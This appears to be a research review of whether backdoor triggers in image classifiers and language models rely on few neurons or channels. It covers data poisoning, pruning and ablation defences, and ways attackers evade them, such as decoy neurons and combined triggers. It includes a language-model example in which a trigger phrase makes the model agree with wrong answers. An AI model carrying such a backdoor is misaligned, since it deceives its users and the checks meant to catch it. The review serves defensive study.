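# Shortcut learning in backdoored neural networks: do triggers rely on a few neurons or channels, and how can that be tested?

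## What is a backdoor, and what does it mean for a network to rely on a few units?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network during training. The network does what its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but gives an output the attacker chose when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, a pair of sunglasses, a phrase or a style of writing. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack and considered two kinds of victim, people who pay an outside firm to train a network and people who download a trained network and adapt it. Both can measure accuracy on held-out examples, but a backdoored network passes that check.

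Many defences assume that the trigger in a backdoored network acts through a few neurons or channels, whereas the network uses many to process ordinary inputs. This assumption can mean several things, and good evidence for one meaning may not support another well.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means altering some of the training examples before the network is trained as usual. Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) give a typical example in *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*. Their training data was CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cars, cats and frogs. They pasted a black-and-white patch of three by three pixels, less than 1% of the image, onto 5% of the photographs and labelled all of these as a single class, the target class. They then trained a ResNet-18,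 a common image classifier with eighteen layers. The trained network classified 92.02% of unaltered test photographs correctly. When the test photographs carried the patch, the network put 96.96% of them in the target class, whatever they showed.

In symbols, a triggered image is x̃ = (1 − m)x + mδ, where x is the original image, δ is the trigger's content, and m is a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) distinguishes "dirty-label" poisoning, where the attacker also changes the label, as in the case above, from "clean-label" poisoning, where the attacker adds the trigger but keeps the correct label.

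The two percentages in the CIFAR-10 case are the standard measures of an attack. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that get the target output, or the fraction of test inputs x for which F(τ(x)) = t, where F is the network, τ(x) is the input with the trigger added and t is the target. *BITE* (2022), which describes an attack on text classifiers, counts only test items that do not already belong to the target class. If target-class items were included, a perfectly accurate ten-class network that ignored the trigger would still have an ASR of about 10% on a balanced test set. Even when they are excluded, an unpoisoned network will misclassify a few triggered images as the target class, so the right baseline for a successful repair is the ASR of an unpoisoned network, which may not be zero.

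Clean accuracy measures how well the backdoor is hidden. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without a backdoor, and in some cases it was lower.

The same method works on language models, though the target is often a behaviour rather than a class. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example. The owner trains a model to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some training examples and rewards agreement with the user on those. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima without the phrase and Quito with it. ASR here is the share of triggered questions on which the model follows the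 wrong suggestion. The wrong answer differs from question to question, so there is no fixed output to look for.

### The parts of a network that one can count

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using learned weights, then passes the result through a non-linear function: aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The numbers in aᵢ are activations, one for each neuron in the layer. In image classifiers, most layers are convolutional, which means they apply small filters at every position in the image. The neurons that share a filter form a channel, which maps where the filter's pattern occurs. The digit classifier in *BadNets* had 16 channels in its first convolutional layer and 32 in its second. Writers on backdoors often call a channel a "neuron". In *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), for example, pruning a neuron means removing one output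 channel.

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, a small network with thousands of neurons that processes each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to a shared running total called the residual stream. Researchers also use a separately trained tool to extract learned feature directions, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. "Unit" here means whichever of these researchers are counting or removing.

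The choice of unit changes what "few" means. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five language models that had between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. They extracted circuits, which are subsets of units and connections that carry out one behaviour, for six ordinary tasks. At the level of heads and blocks, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing its own. At the level of neurons, the circuits were specific to their tasks but unstable. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. None of these tasks involved a trigger. Still, any claim that a behaviour "uses few units" should name the unit, because a backdoor could look concentrated when counted in one unit and diffuse when counted in another.

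Researchers test whether a unit matters by ablating it, which means switching it off and seeing what changes. Zero ablation sets the unit's output to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for most units. Reliance is how much an output changes when someone ablates or disturbs given units. Concentration is the degree to which that reliance falls on few units instead of many.

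### Three meanings of "shortcut"

The idea that backdoors are concentrated owes a good deal to the word "shortcut", which has three meanings in this literature.

A shortcut usually means a learned decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*). One of the paper's examples is a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays well on scans from the hospitals in its training data, but surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

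The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a shortcut as reliance on a feature that correlates with the label but is irrelevant to the intended task. It lists data poisoning as a deliberate way to create such correlations. A trigger closely fits this description because the black-and-white patch has nothing to do with the target class but accompanies that label every time in the poisoned data.

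The hospital token and the signs of disease usually indicated the same answer, so the network could use the token instead of the medical rule. In a relabelled photograph, however, the patch and the picture indicate different answers, and only the patch predicts the label. The network has to keep the ordinary rule for clean images and add another for patched ones, which is why its accuracy on clean images stays high. Clean-label poisoning is closer to the hospital case because the picture and the patch indicate the same label.

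Other authors use "shortcut" for a path through the network. *Be Persistent* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2024) describes an "unusually direct path" from input to output, and notes that the belief that backdoors create such a path is common but informal. The main evidence for it comes from *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (2021), in which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues trained 70 ResNet-18 networks on clean images of handwritten digits and another 70 on poisoned ones. They fed both groups a mixture of clean and triggered images and computed how strongly the activations of each pair of neurons correlated. They then linked neurons whose correlation exceeded a threshold, and looked for loops of links that persisted over a wide range of thresholds. In the poisoned networks, the most persistent loop contained a link between a neuron near the input and one near the output, whereas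 such links hardly ever appeared in the clean networks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) repeats the finding.

The difference between the two groups is real, but it does not show that the path is narrow. The links are correlations, so two linked neurons may have no direct connection. An early neuron that detects the patch and a late neuron that favours the target class will be correlated whether the signal between them passes through two channels or two hundred. Zheng and colleagues also found that neurons in poisoned networks were more correlated with one another on average. They suggest that learning the trigger may make more neurons active, which fits poorly with the idea that the trigger relies on a few dedicated neurons.

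Finally, "shortcut" can refer to part of a network's architecture. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) describes "shortcut connections", now usually called skip connections, which carry the input x of a group of layers around them and add it to their output F(x), giving F(x) + x. Every ResNet has them, whether or not it has been poisoned. Yang and colleagues tested whether backdoors depend on these connections by multiplying the skipped signal by a factor γ between 0 and 1. In a trained network, lowering γ in certain layers reduced ASR faster than clean accuracy. But when they applied a small γ throughout training, the network learned the backdoor about as well as before. Known attacks also succeed on networks without skip connections.

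Removing the skip connection entirely from the most critical layer reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell to 14.30%. On a traffic-sign dataset, ASR fell to 0.65% and clean accuracy stayed at 97.61%. So a skip connection can carry a good part of a trigger's signal in some networks, but a backdoor can work without one.

These meanings are easy to confuse. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses a network with a "shortcut branch", which is part of the architecture. The method assumes that this branch will pick up poisoned samples early in training, which is a claim about learned rules. The assumption may well hold for a branch designed for the purpose. But a rule that is simple to state in terms of the input ("if the patch is there, answer car") need not, in general, be simple in terms of units. A network could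 implement it with one channel or with a slight shift in every channel.

### Active, necessary and sufficient units

"Backdoor neuron" is an equally loose term. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) notes that one defence applies it to neurons inactive on clean data, another applies it to neurons sensitive to adversarial noise, and a third uses how much the trigger changes each neuron's activation. Such definitions involve three claims that need separate tests.

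The weakest claim is that few units are *active*, meaning that the trigger changes the activations of only a few. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) measures this with "trigger-activated change", the size of the difference between a channel's activation maps on the same image with and without the trigger, averaged over test images. Only someone who has the trigger can compute it. In the last convolutional layer of a poisoned traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that responded only when the trigger was present.

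Activity alone does not show that the output depends on those neurons. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found a negative correlation (−0.428) between how selectively a channel responded to one class and how much damage its removal did. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that ablating the most class-selective channels of a trained ResNet-50 did less harm than ablating random ones. Triggers may behave differently from the ordinary image classes in these studies, but that has to be tested.

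Units are *necessary* if the target output stops when someone ablates them. For a backdoor this means that ASR falls, and it is informative only if clean accuracy holds up, since removing enough of any network will stop every behaviour it has. It also needs a control. Li and Subramani remove the chosen circuit, then remove a random set of the same size and the same mix of unit types, and define necessity as

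(accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact network.

The formula applies directly to triggers if ASR replaces accuracy. Pruning defences, beginning with *Fine-Pruning*, depend on claims of necessity. *SafeSeek* (2026) makes such a claim for language models, reporting that removing a very sparse set of connections eliminates a backdoor and leaves general ability intact.

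Units are *sufficient* if they produce the target output when all the others are removed. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, uses the simplest form of this test, setting every component outside the chosen subset to zero and checking whether the behaviour remains. Sufficiency is a demanding standard in a deep network because the units must include a complete path from input to output, whereas a single channel can be necessary if it is a bottleneck.

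In a looser sense, a unit is sufficient if stimulating it produces the target output with the rest of the network intact. The defence Artificial Brain Stimulation assumes that a backdoored network contains a single neuron that can do this for any input. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) shows how to evade this defence with a trigger that works only when a yellow triangle and a red square appear together, so that no single neuron is enough.

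That counterexample belongs to a wider problem. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other, and illustrate this with logic gates. Applied to a trigger that acts through just two channels, A and B, their point looks like this:

| How the channels combine | Ablate A | Ablate A and B | Keep A, ablate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | Attack fails | Attack fails | Attack fails |
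| Either is enough (OR) | Attack works | Attack fails | Attack works |

The backdoor is equally concentrated in both rows. A researcher who ablates one channel at a time would find two necessary channels in the AND network and none in the OR network, and might wrongly conclude that the OR network spreads its backdoor widely. Real networks also contain redundancy like the OR network's. In some language models, ablating an important attention head causes a previously inactive backup head to take over much of its function. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives redundancy as a possible reason why single-unit and cumulative ablation studies have disagreed. It is therefore safer to test sets of units than one unit at a time.

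Activation patching is a less disruptive alternative to ablation. To test whether a unit is sufficient to produce the target output, the researcher copies its activation from a run on a triggered input into a run on the matching clean input and checks whether that output appears. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the unit is necessary. (Interpretability papers often call the input that elicits the behaviour "clean", which for a backdoor would be the triggered one.) A unit close to the output easily passes the sufficiency test because its activation already reflects everything that earlier layers computed from the trigger, so passing is weak evidence of how many units detected the trigger.

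With these terms the hypothesis that a trigger relies on a few units becomes something that an experiment could refute. It has three parts:

- **Necessity.** Some small set of units exists whose ablation brings ASR down to the level of a network that nobody poisoned, with little loss of clean accuracy and far more effect than the ablation of a random set of the same size.
- **Sufficiency.** Some small set of units still produces the target output on triggered inputs after the ablation of everything else.
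- **Contrast.** Ordinary classes or behaviours in the same network need much larger sets to pass the same tests.

A network may satisfy one part and fail another, and different defences rely on different parts. Pruning requires only that the units be necessary. A scanner that stimulates neurons one by one requires a single unit to be sufficient in the looser sense. A method that searches an unfamiliar network for suspicious concentration requires the contrast, because if benign features are just as concentrated, it will flag them too.

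## What was found inside backdoored image classifiers?

The idea that triggers rely on a few units comes from the paper that introduced the attack, in which Gu and colleagues examined the networks they had backdoored. In the handwritten-digit classifier, the trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner of the image, which is always dark in the clean images. Some of the sixteen filters in the first convolutional layer had become detectors for the trigger. Gu and colleagues took this as a sign that deeper layers would also code the trigger sparsely, with few active neurons.

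The researchers also looked for filters dedicated to the trigger in a network that reads American traffic signs, where the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. They found none in the first layer. They think this is because signs, and therefore the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may build its trigger detector over several layers. In the last convolutional layer, they compared each neuron's average activation on clean images with its average on triggered images, and found three groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger. The trigger did not affect the other neurons in that layer.

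These averages measure only activity, but a further experiment gives some evidence that the neurons also affected the output. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers and retrained the rest of the network on clean Swedish signs, as someone who had downloaded it might do. The same neurons still fired on the trigger. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network retrained in the same way from an American one without a backdoor. They then repeated the retraining after multiplying the weights into the three groups of neurons by a constant. With a factor of 20, accuracy fell to 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on triggered ones. With a factor of 100, it fell to 59.4% and 30.8%.

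Amplifying these neurons therefore makes the trigger stronger. The drop in accuracy on clean signs suggests that the neurons were also active on ordinary Swedish signs, since amplifying an inactive neuron changes nothing. But Gu and colleagues did not try removing the neurons, so they did not establish whether the backdoor needed them.

### Removing the quietest neurons first

A year later, Liu and colleagues ran the missing ablation. They first found the same pattern of activity in a face-recognition network and a speech-recognition network, and they called the neurons that fire only on the trigger "backdoor neurons". This pattern suggested a defence. A defender usually has clean inputs but not the trigger, so they can look for neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and remove those.

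They ran clean inputs through the network and recorded the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer. Then they removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measured clean accuracy after each removal. They stopped once accuracy fell below a preset limit.

They tried this on three backdoors. The face network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one target person. The speech network classified a spoken digit as the next digit up when a certain noise accompanied it. The traffic-sign network misclassified any sign with a Post-it note on it.

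Pruning went through roughly three phases. The first neurons removed were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The next neurons responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and removing them lowered the attack success rate (ASR) while clean accuracy held. Pruning then reached the neurons that clean inputs use, and clean accuracy began to fall. When Liu and colleagues allowed clean accuracy to drop by 4%, ASR fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The traffic-sign figure is not quite comparable with the others. Any wrong category counted as a success in that test, so they defined ASR as 1 − (accuracy on triggered signs ÷ accuracy on clean signs), which means that every extra mistake on a triggered sign raises ASR, whatever caused it.

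This is good evidence that the three backdoors depended on neurons that clean inputs hardly use, but poor evidence that they depended on *few* neurons. ASR fell only after 68% to 82% of the neurons in the layer had been removed. The last convolutional layer of the speech network has 256 channels, so that range means removing 174 to 210 of them. Many of those were idle on every input and had nothing to do with the backdoor, but the order of removal doesn't show how many. It shows only that the backdoor neurons came after the idle ones and before the ones that clean inputs activate strongly. The sharp fall in ASR doesn't establish that only a few neurons mattered either, because a highly redundant backdoor would also keep working until the last few of its neurons were removed, and then fail suddenly.

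Fine-tuning gave some indirect support for the separation between clean and backdoor neurons. Further training on clean data adjusts a neuron's weights only if some clean input activates it, so neurons that are inactive on clean inputs should stay unchanged. In the traffic-sign network, fine-tuning without pruning lowered ASR only from 99.1% to 92.1%, and in the speech network from 77% to 43.5%. But in the face network, it lowered ASR from 100% to 0%. Either some of that network's backdoor neurons were active on clean faces, or changes elsewhere in the network were enough to disable the backdoor.

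Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can build a backdoor that doesn't rely on idle neurons. The attacker trains a network on clean data, prunes its idle neurons, trains the pruned network on poisoned data, and then restores the idle neurons as decoys, with biases low enough to keep them idle. In a face network made this way, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were idle on both clean and triggered faces, which activated the same remaining neurons. Pruning the least active neurons removed the decoys, and by the time ASR fell, clean accuracy was already below 23%.

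In the traffic-sign network, the shared set was only about 3% of the layer, yet clean accuracy before any defence was 82.0%, against 84.9% for the ordinary backdoored network. Classifying clean images therefore also needed very little of the layer, although telling three kinds of sign apart is an easy task. This weakens the supposed contrast between triggers and ordinary features.

### Removing the most responsive neurons first

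Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, came closer to counting the neurons involved. They ranked neurons by how much more active they were on triggered images than on clean ones. The attack still worked when they kept only the top 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer and set the rest of that layer to zero.

But when they removed neurons from the top of the same list, in a network that sorts traffic signs into 43 classes, they had to remove about 30% of the layer before ASR came close to zero. This reduced clean accuracy by about five percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to redundancy, because lower-ranked neurons can still trigger the backdoor after the top ones are removed. The backdoor therefore looks extremely concentrated when tested for sufficiency but fairly diffuse when tested for necessity.

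The results of pruning also depended on the layer. In a face network, pruning the second-to-last layer, which had only 160 neurons, lowered ASR to 1.6% but cut clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%, because it also removed neurons used for clean images. When Wang and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer instead, they brought ASR below 1% in all four networks that they had backdoored by poisoning. They removed at most 8% of the neurons and lost less than 0.8% of clean accuracy.

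The 8% figure supports concentration better than anything in *Fine-Pruning* because it is an upper bound on how many neurons need to be removed. The 1% figure is weaker evidence because neurons so close to the output easily pass a test of sufficiency.

### The trigger feature hypothesis

In *Randomized Channel Shuffling*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed the trigger feature hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes trigger features in only a few channels but needs many channels to encode the features of clean images well enough to classify them. They based it on earlier reports of dormant neurons and on the view that triggers are shortcuts, which are easier to learn than the features of the task.

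To test whether triggers rely on a few channels, Cai and colleagues defined a channel's activation level as the average magnitude of the values in its output map. They counted a channel as active if its level was above 20% of the highest level in its layer. In the second-to-last layer of a network with a patch trigger, exactly one channel was active when the input carried the trigger, while clean inputs produced a much more even spread. They saw the same tendency with a clean-label attack and with WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. In all of these attacks, the difference between triggered and clean inputs was clearer in late layers than in early ones. They then used this difference in a method that detects backdoors by shuffling channels.

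The single active channel is the most striking observation in this early work, but the counting rule exaggerates it because the threshold scales with the strongest channel's activation. Suppose a layer has ten channels, all with an activation level of 1 on clean images. The threshold is then 0.2, and all ten count as active. If the trigger raises one channel to 6, the threshold rises to 1.2 and only that channel counts as active, even though the other nine haven't changed. A count of one therefore means that one channel is much stronger than the rest, which may still be active.

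A fair comparison also requires clean images from a single class, preferably the target class, because triggered images all end up in one class. Clean images from ten classes could produce an even average across ten channels even if each class had its own channel. Like the first observations in *BadNets*, these counts measure only activity, so they don't show whether the attack depends on the one highly active channel.

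### Where in the network the trigger takes effect

Some earlier work had pointed to the late layers. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) attached six small classifiers at intervals along a trained image classifier, each of which predicts the class from what the network has computed up to that point. They froze the original weights, so the backdoor didn't change. The network was a VGG-16, a common design with no skip connections, and the trigger was a small white square that made it classify CIFAR-10 images as dogs. The network classified 92% of clean images correctly and 98% of triggered ones as dogs.

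The internal classifiers showed the correct answer surviving for a long way into the network:

| Where the prediction comes from | Triggered images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Fourth internal classifier | 87% |
| Fifth internal classifier | 76% |
| Sixth internal classifier | 38% |
| Final output | 12% |

Kaya and colleagues placed the fourth classifier about 60% of the way through the network's computation and the sixth about 90% of the way. Stopping at the first classifier with more than 80% confidence raised accuracy on triggered images from 12% to 84% and reduced the share classified as dogs from 98% to 17%.

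This locates where in the network the target class becomes the top prediction, which may be well after the network detects the square. Clean images give an internal classifier no basis for associating a square with dogs, so the signal from a square detector could be present from the first layer on without changing that classifier's predictions.

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) gives direct evidence from a small network that the important neurons can be in early layers. The network, trained on handwritten digits, had two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and an output layer. Pruning just two neurons in the second convolutional layer reduced ASR to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. When only the later, fully connected layer was pruned, removing 150 of its 512 neurons still left ASR at 4.42% and reduced clean accuracy to 92.48%. The paper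 conjectures that the neurons most related to a simple trigger tend to be in shallow layers. The two-neuron result is about as close as this early work comes to showing the strong form of the necessity claim, though digits are the easiest case.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments on ResNet-18, weakening the skip connection at some layers lowered ASR well before it lowered clean accuracy. These critical layers included two near the middle of the network, one in the second and one in the third of its four stages. They were similar for the patch attack and WaNet, even though the two attacks use very different triggers. Yang and colleagues think the architecture and training data probably determine which layers are critical.

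The results of removing the critical skip connection altogether are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, removal reduced ASR to exactly zero for the other three attacks tested, but clean accuracy collapsed, as it had with the patch. A network that guessed evenly among ten classes would still choose the target class about 10% of the time. An ASR of zero therefore means that the damaged network had stopped assigning triggered images from other classes to the target class, which could happen whether or not the backdoor ran through the missing connection. On traffic signs, where removal had worked cleanly for the patch, a fainter, blended version of the trigger kept an ASR of 25.13%, and with WaNet clean accuracy collapsed to 22.41%. A skip connection also carries all the channels of its layer at once, so these experiments provide evidence about the backdoor's depth but not about how many channels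 it uses.

The results on depth are compatible if a network detects the trigger in its early or middle layers and converts that detection into a class near the end. In that case, concentration in the last layers is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the signal from a trigger, like the signal from an ordinary cat or frog, must eventually narrow to a high score for one class.

### The same pruning on more attacks

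The early studies covered only a few attacks, and several of their triggers were simple patches. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later compared 12 attacks and 17 defences in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. They found that most attacks leave prominent neurons in the weights, meaning channels whose output changes unusually strongly when the trigger appears.

Prominence here again means activity, but Xu and colleagues also pruned the networks. After *Fine-Pruning*, seven of the 12 attacks on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 still had an ASR above 60%. Only one did after adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), the method from the two-neuron digit experiment, which finds neurons by disturbing their weights until the backdoor appears. The table gives the ASR for five of the 12 attacks.

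| Attack | No defence | *Fine-Pruning* | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100% | 71.71% | 1.06% |
| Blend (a picture mixed into the image) | 100% | 99.99% | 0.33% |
| WaNet (warping) | 99.37% | 4.60% | 0.49% |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 100% | 93.57% | 24.43% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 99.64% | 96.54% | 49.18% |

With the patch and the blended picture, ANP reduced clean accuracy by less than two percentage points. Those networks contained neurons that the backdoor needed but the ordinary task mostly did not. Ranking neurons by how inactive they were on clean images did not find enough of them, which is evidence against the belief that backdoor neurons are dormant. The results neither support nor weaken the belief that backdoor neurons are few, because a low ASR does not show how many neurons a method had to remove.

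One possible reason dormancy fails is that the network learns the trigger with neurons that clean samples already use, which leaves no idle neuron to remove. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) gives this explanation for clean-label attacks on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. Pruning from the least active neuron upwards, while allowing clean accuracy to fall by up to four percentage points, left ASR unchanged in three of the cases tested. The largest drop in any other case was 28 points, with a standard error of 27.

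That would fit the label-consistent and Narcissus attacks in the table, but it cannot be the full explanation, because *Fine-Pruning* did no better against Blend, whose poisoned images carry false labels. A trigger that shares neurons with the processing of clean images may also still use only a few of them. For example, it could act through two channels that are highly active on every clean image, and pruning that starts with the least active channels would reach those two last.

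## Why would training put a trigger into few units?

The usual explanation is based on how networks learn. During training, a program measures the network's error on a batch of examples with a loss function. It then computes the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In a typical attack, all the poisoned samples contain the same pattern and carry the same label, so they produce nearly the same shift. These shifts add up, and the network learns the trigger early. A few units are enough to detect a small fixed pattern, so according to this explanation, the trigger ends up in whichever few spare units happened to respond to it.

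There is good evidence that networks learn most triggers early and that this interferes little with the main task. The evidence that learning a trigger early confines it to a few units is much weaker.

### Why networks learn most triggers early

Suppose a batch of 100 examples contains ten poisoned ones, and each example's gradient has length 1. If the ten poisoned gradients point in the same direction, their sum has length 10. If the 90 clean gradients pointed in unrelated directions, they would largely cancel, and their sum would have a length of about √90, or 9.5. Real clean gradients align to some extent, because images of the same class share features. Still, the example shows how a tenth of the data could affect the weights about as much as the rest.

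Triggers also benefit from simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple features even when more complex ones would work as well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) shows an extreme form of this bias on data where a simple feature and several complex ones each predict the label perfectly. The trained networks still classified perfectly when the complex features were shuffled between examples, but did no better than chance when the simple feature was shuffled.

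*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) explains the bias as a kind of data compression. A rule has to be described once, but it then shortens the description of every label it predicts. The theory implies that a network with little data will learn a simple shortcut, and will move to complex features only when there is enough data for their better predictions to save more than their longer description adds.

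Simplicity bias would favor learning a trigger because the rule is simple and reduces the loss on every poisoned sample. More data won't necessarily remove the trigger, because a relabelled image has no other feature that predicts its new label better. Simplicity bias can affect which feature the network relies on only in clean-label poisoning, where the image's ordinary features also predict the label.

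The measured learning speeds fit this account. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 13 attacks. After ten epochs (passes through the training data), ASR was between 93% and 100%, while clean accuracy was between 68% and 82% and took much longer to reach its final 90% to 94%.

To measure the gradients directly, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* added a shallow branch of two convolutional blocks to a deeper classifier, averaged the two branches' predictions and trained them together on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. At several points in training, it compared the size of the gradient at the shallow branch's class scores with the size at the deep branch's. The ratio was about 1 for all samples before training and stayed there for clean samples. Within six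 epochs, it had passed 20 for samples with the *BadNets* patch and 1,000 for two clean-label attacks, SIG and PCBA.

The shallow branch learns triggers first, but the gradient ratios exaggerate its lead. Because the experiment averages the branches' probabilities, the gradient at each branch is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the branch gives to the sample's label. If the shallow branch gives the label a probability of 0.5 and the deep branch gives it 0.01, the shallow branch's gradient is about 25 times as large. A branch that gets slightly ahead therefore receives most of the gradient, which puts it further ahead.

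The designers also gave the shallow branch an attention mechanism to help it find triggers quickly. This mechanism multiplies the feature maps by a learned map of important regions. The effect is temporary, because without further measures the deep branch eventually learns the backdoor too.

The paper's own measurements suggest that a trigger needs few layers. A shallow branch can still have many units, and the designers gave this one as many output channels as the main network. The paper also says that poisoned samples need only a few neurons, but it takes this claim from *Fine-Pruning* and does not count the neurons.

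### How separate the backdoor is from the main task

If a trigger has its own units, learning the main task should barely affect it. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested this by training a network on poisoned data for ten epochs and then on clean data alone for another 100 epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and the attack success rate was still 100% at the end.

They explain this with an approximation. If further training changes the weights by Δθ, the network's output on a triggered input changes by about ∇f · Δθ, where ∇f is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. When the two vectors are perpendicular, the product is zero and the backdoor remains intact. The approximation assumes that the network's internal features barely change during training, which is doubtful for a network still training from scratch.

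They also measured how close to perpendicular the two tasks are by averaging the gradient over 1,024 clean images and over 1,024 triggered ones, then computing the angle between the two averages across all the network's weights. They treat an angle of about 70° as effectively perpendicular. For eight of the attacks, the table lists the angle at the end of training and the ASR that remained after *Fine-Pruning*.

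| Attack | Angle | ASR after *Fine-Pruning* |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 78.8° | 1.51% |
| Lira (faint generated noise) | 72.8° | 60.37% |
| Blend (a picture mixed into the image) | 72.6° | 5.93% |
| SIG (fence-like pattern) | 72.2° | 79.08% |
| WaNet (warping) | 65.4° | 1.86% |
| Instagram (photo filter) | 62.4° | 0.58% |
| Reflection (a reflection mixed into the image) | 61.0° | 99.87% |
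| Composite (a combination of ordinary features) | 43.0° | 91.27% |

The angles show partial separation at best. The cosine of 79° is 0.19 and the cosine of 61° is 0.48, so the two gradients overlap considerably for some attacks. For the composite attack, the angle is about the same as the 42.3° reported for a network without a backdoor.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues argue that pruning works best when the angle is large, because the backdoor's neurons are then easier to separate from the others. The top and bottom rows of the table fit this well, but the middle rows do not. SIG and Lira survived pruning, even though their angles are larger than those of WaNet and the photo filter, which did not survive it. Pruning results also vary a good deal between studies. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the patch largely survived *Fine-Pruning* on the same dataset and type of network.

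Even if the angle were exactly 90°, the two tasks could use the same units. In a network with two weights, for example, the main task's gradient could be (1, 1) and the backdoor's (1, −1). These are perpendicular, yet each involves both weights equally. The same can happen with ten million weights. Orthogonality can explain why a backdoor does not affect clean accuracy and survives further training, but a backdoor spread over every unit could also have both properties.

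The share of poisoned data hardly affects the angle. With a patch as the trigger, the angle was 77.9° when 1% of the data was poisoned and 80.2° when 50% was. For all three types of trigger tested, the angle fell to between 47° and 53° when the attacker made the trigger work on images of only one class. The network then has to combine the trigger with the ordinary features of that class, so the two tasks have more in common.

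### Triggers that are not easier to learn

Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue in *FLARE* that two kinds of attack violate an assumption behind many defences, namely that the link between trigger and label is simpler than ordinary features. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts each class to the next one, so the model labels a triggered cat as a deer and a triggered deer as a dog. In an untargeted attack, the attacker gives each poisoned image a random label.

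In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with patch and warping triggers, the attack success rate approached 100% within ten epochs when all the poisoned samples had the same label. In the all-to-all attacks, it stayed below clean accuracy throughout those ten epochs, and in the untargeted attacks it was close to zero.

This is a sound objection to the claim that every backdoor is learned early, but it is weaker evidence about how hard the trigger itself is to learn. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger alone doesn't determine the label. The network must also recognise a cat before it can answer "deer", so ASR can hardly exceed clean accuracy even if the network detects the patch from the first epoch. In an untargeted attack, the label is random, so the network can learn only that the usual label no longer applies.

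Other results from Hou and colleagues suggest that these networks do detect the patch. They plotted the internal activations of clean and triggered images in two dimensions. With the all-to-all patch attack, the two groups were clearly separate in shallow and middle layers, and the separation faded in deeper ones, as one would expect if the network detects the patch first and then combines it with the class. With all-to-all warping, however, the groups overlapped in most layers, so the explanation may not cover less conspicuous triggers.

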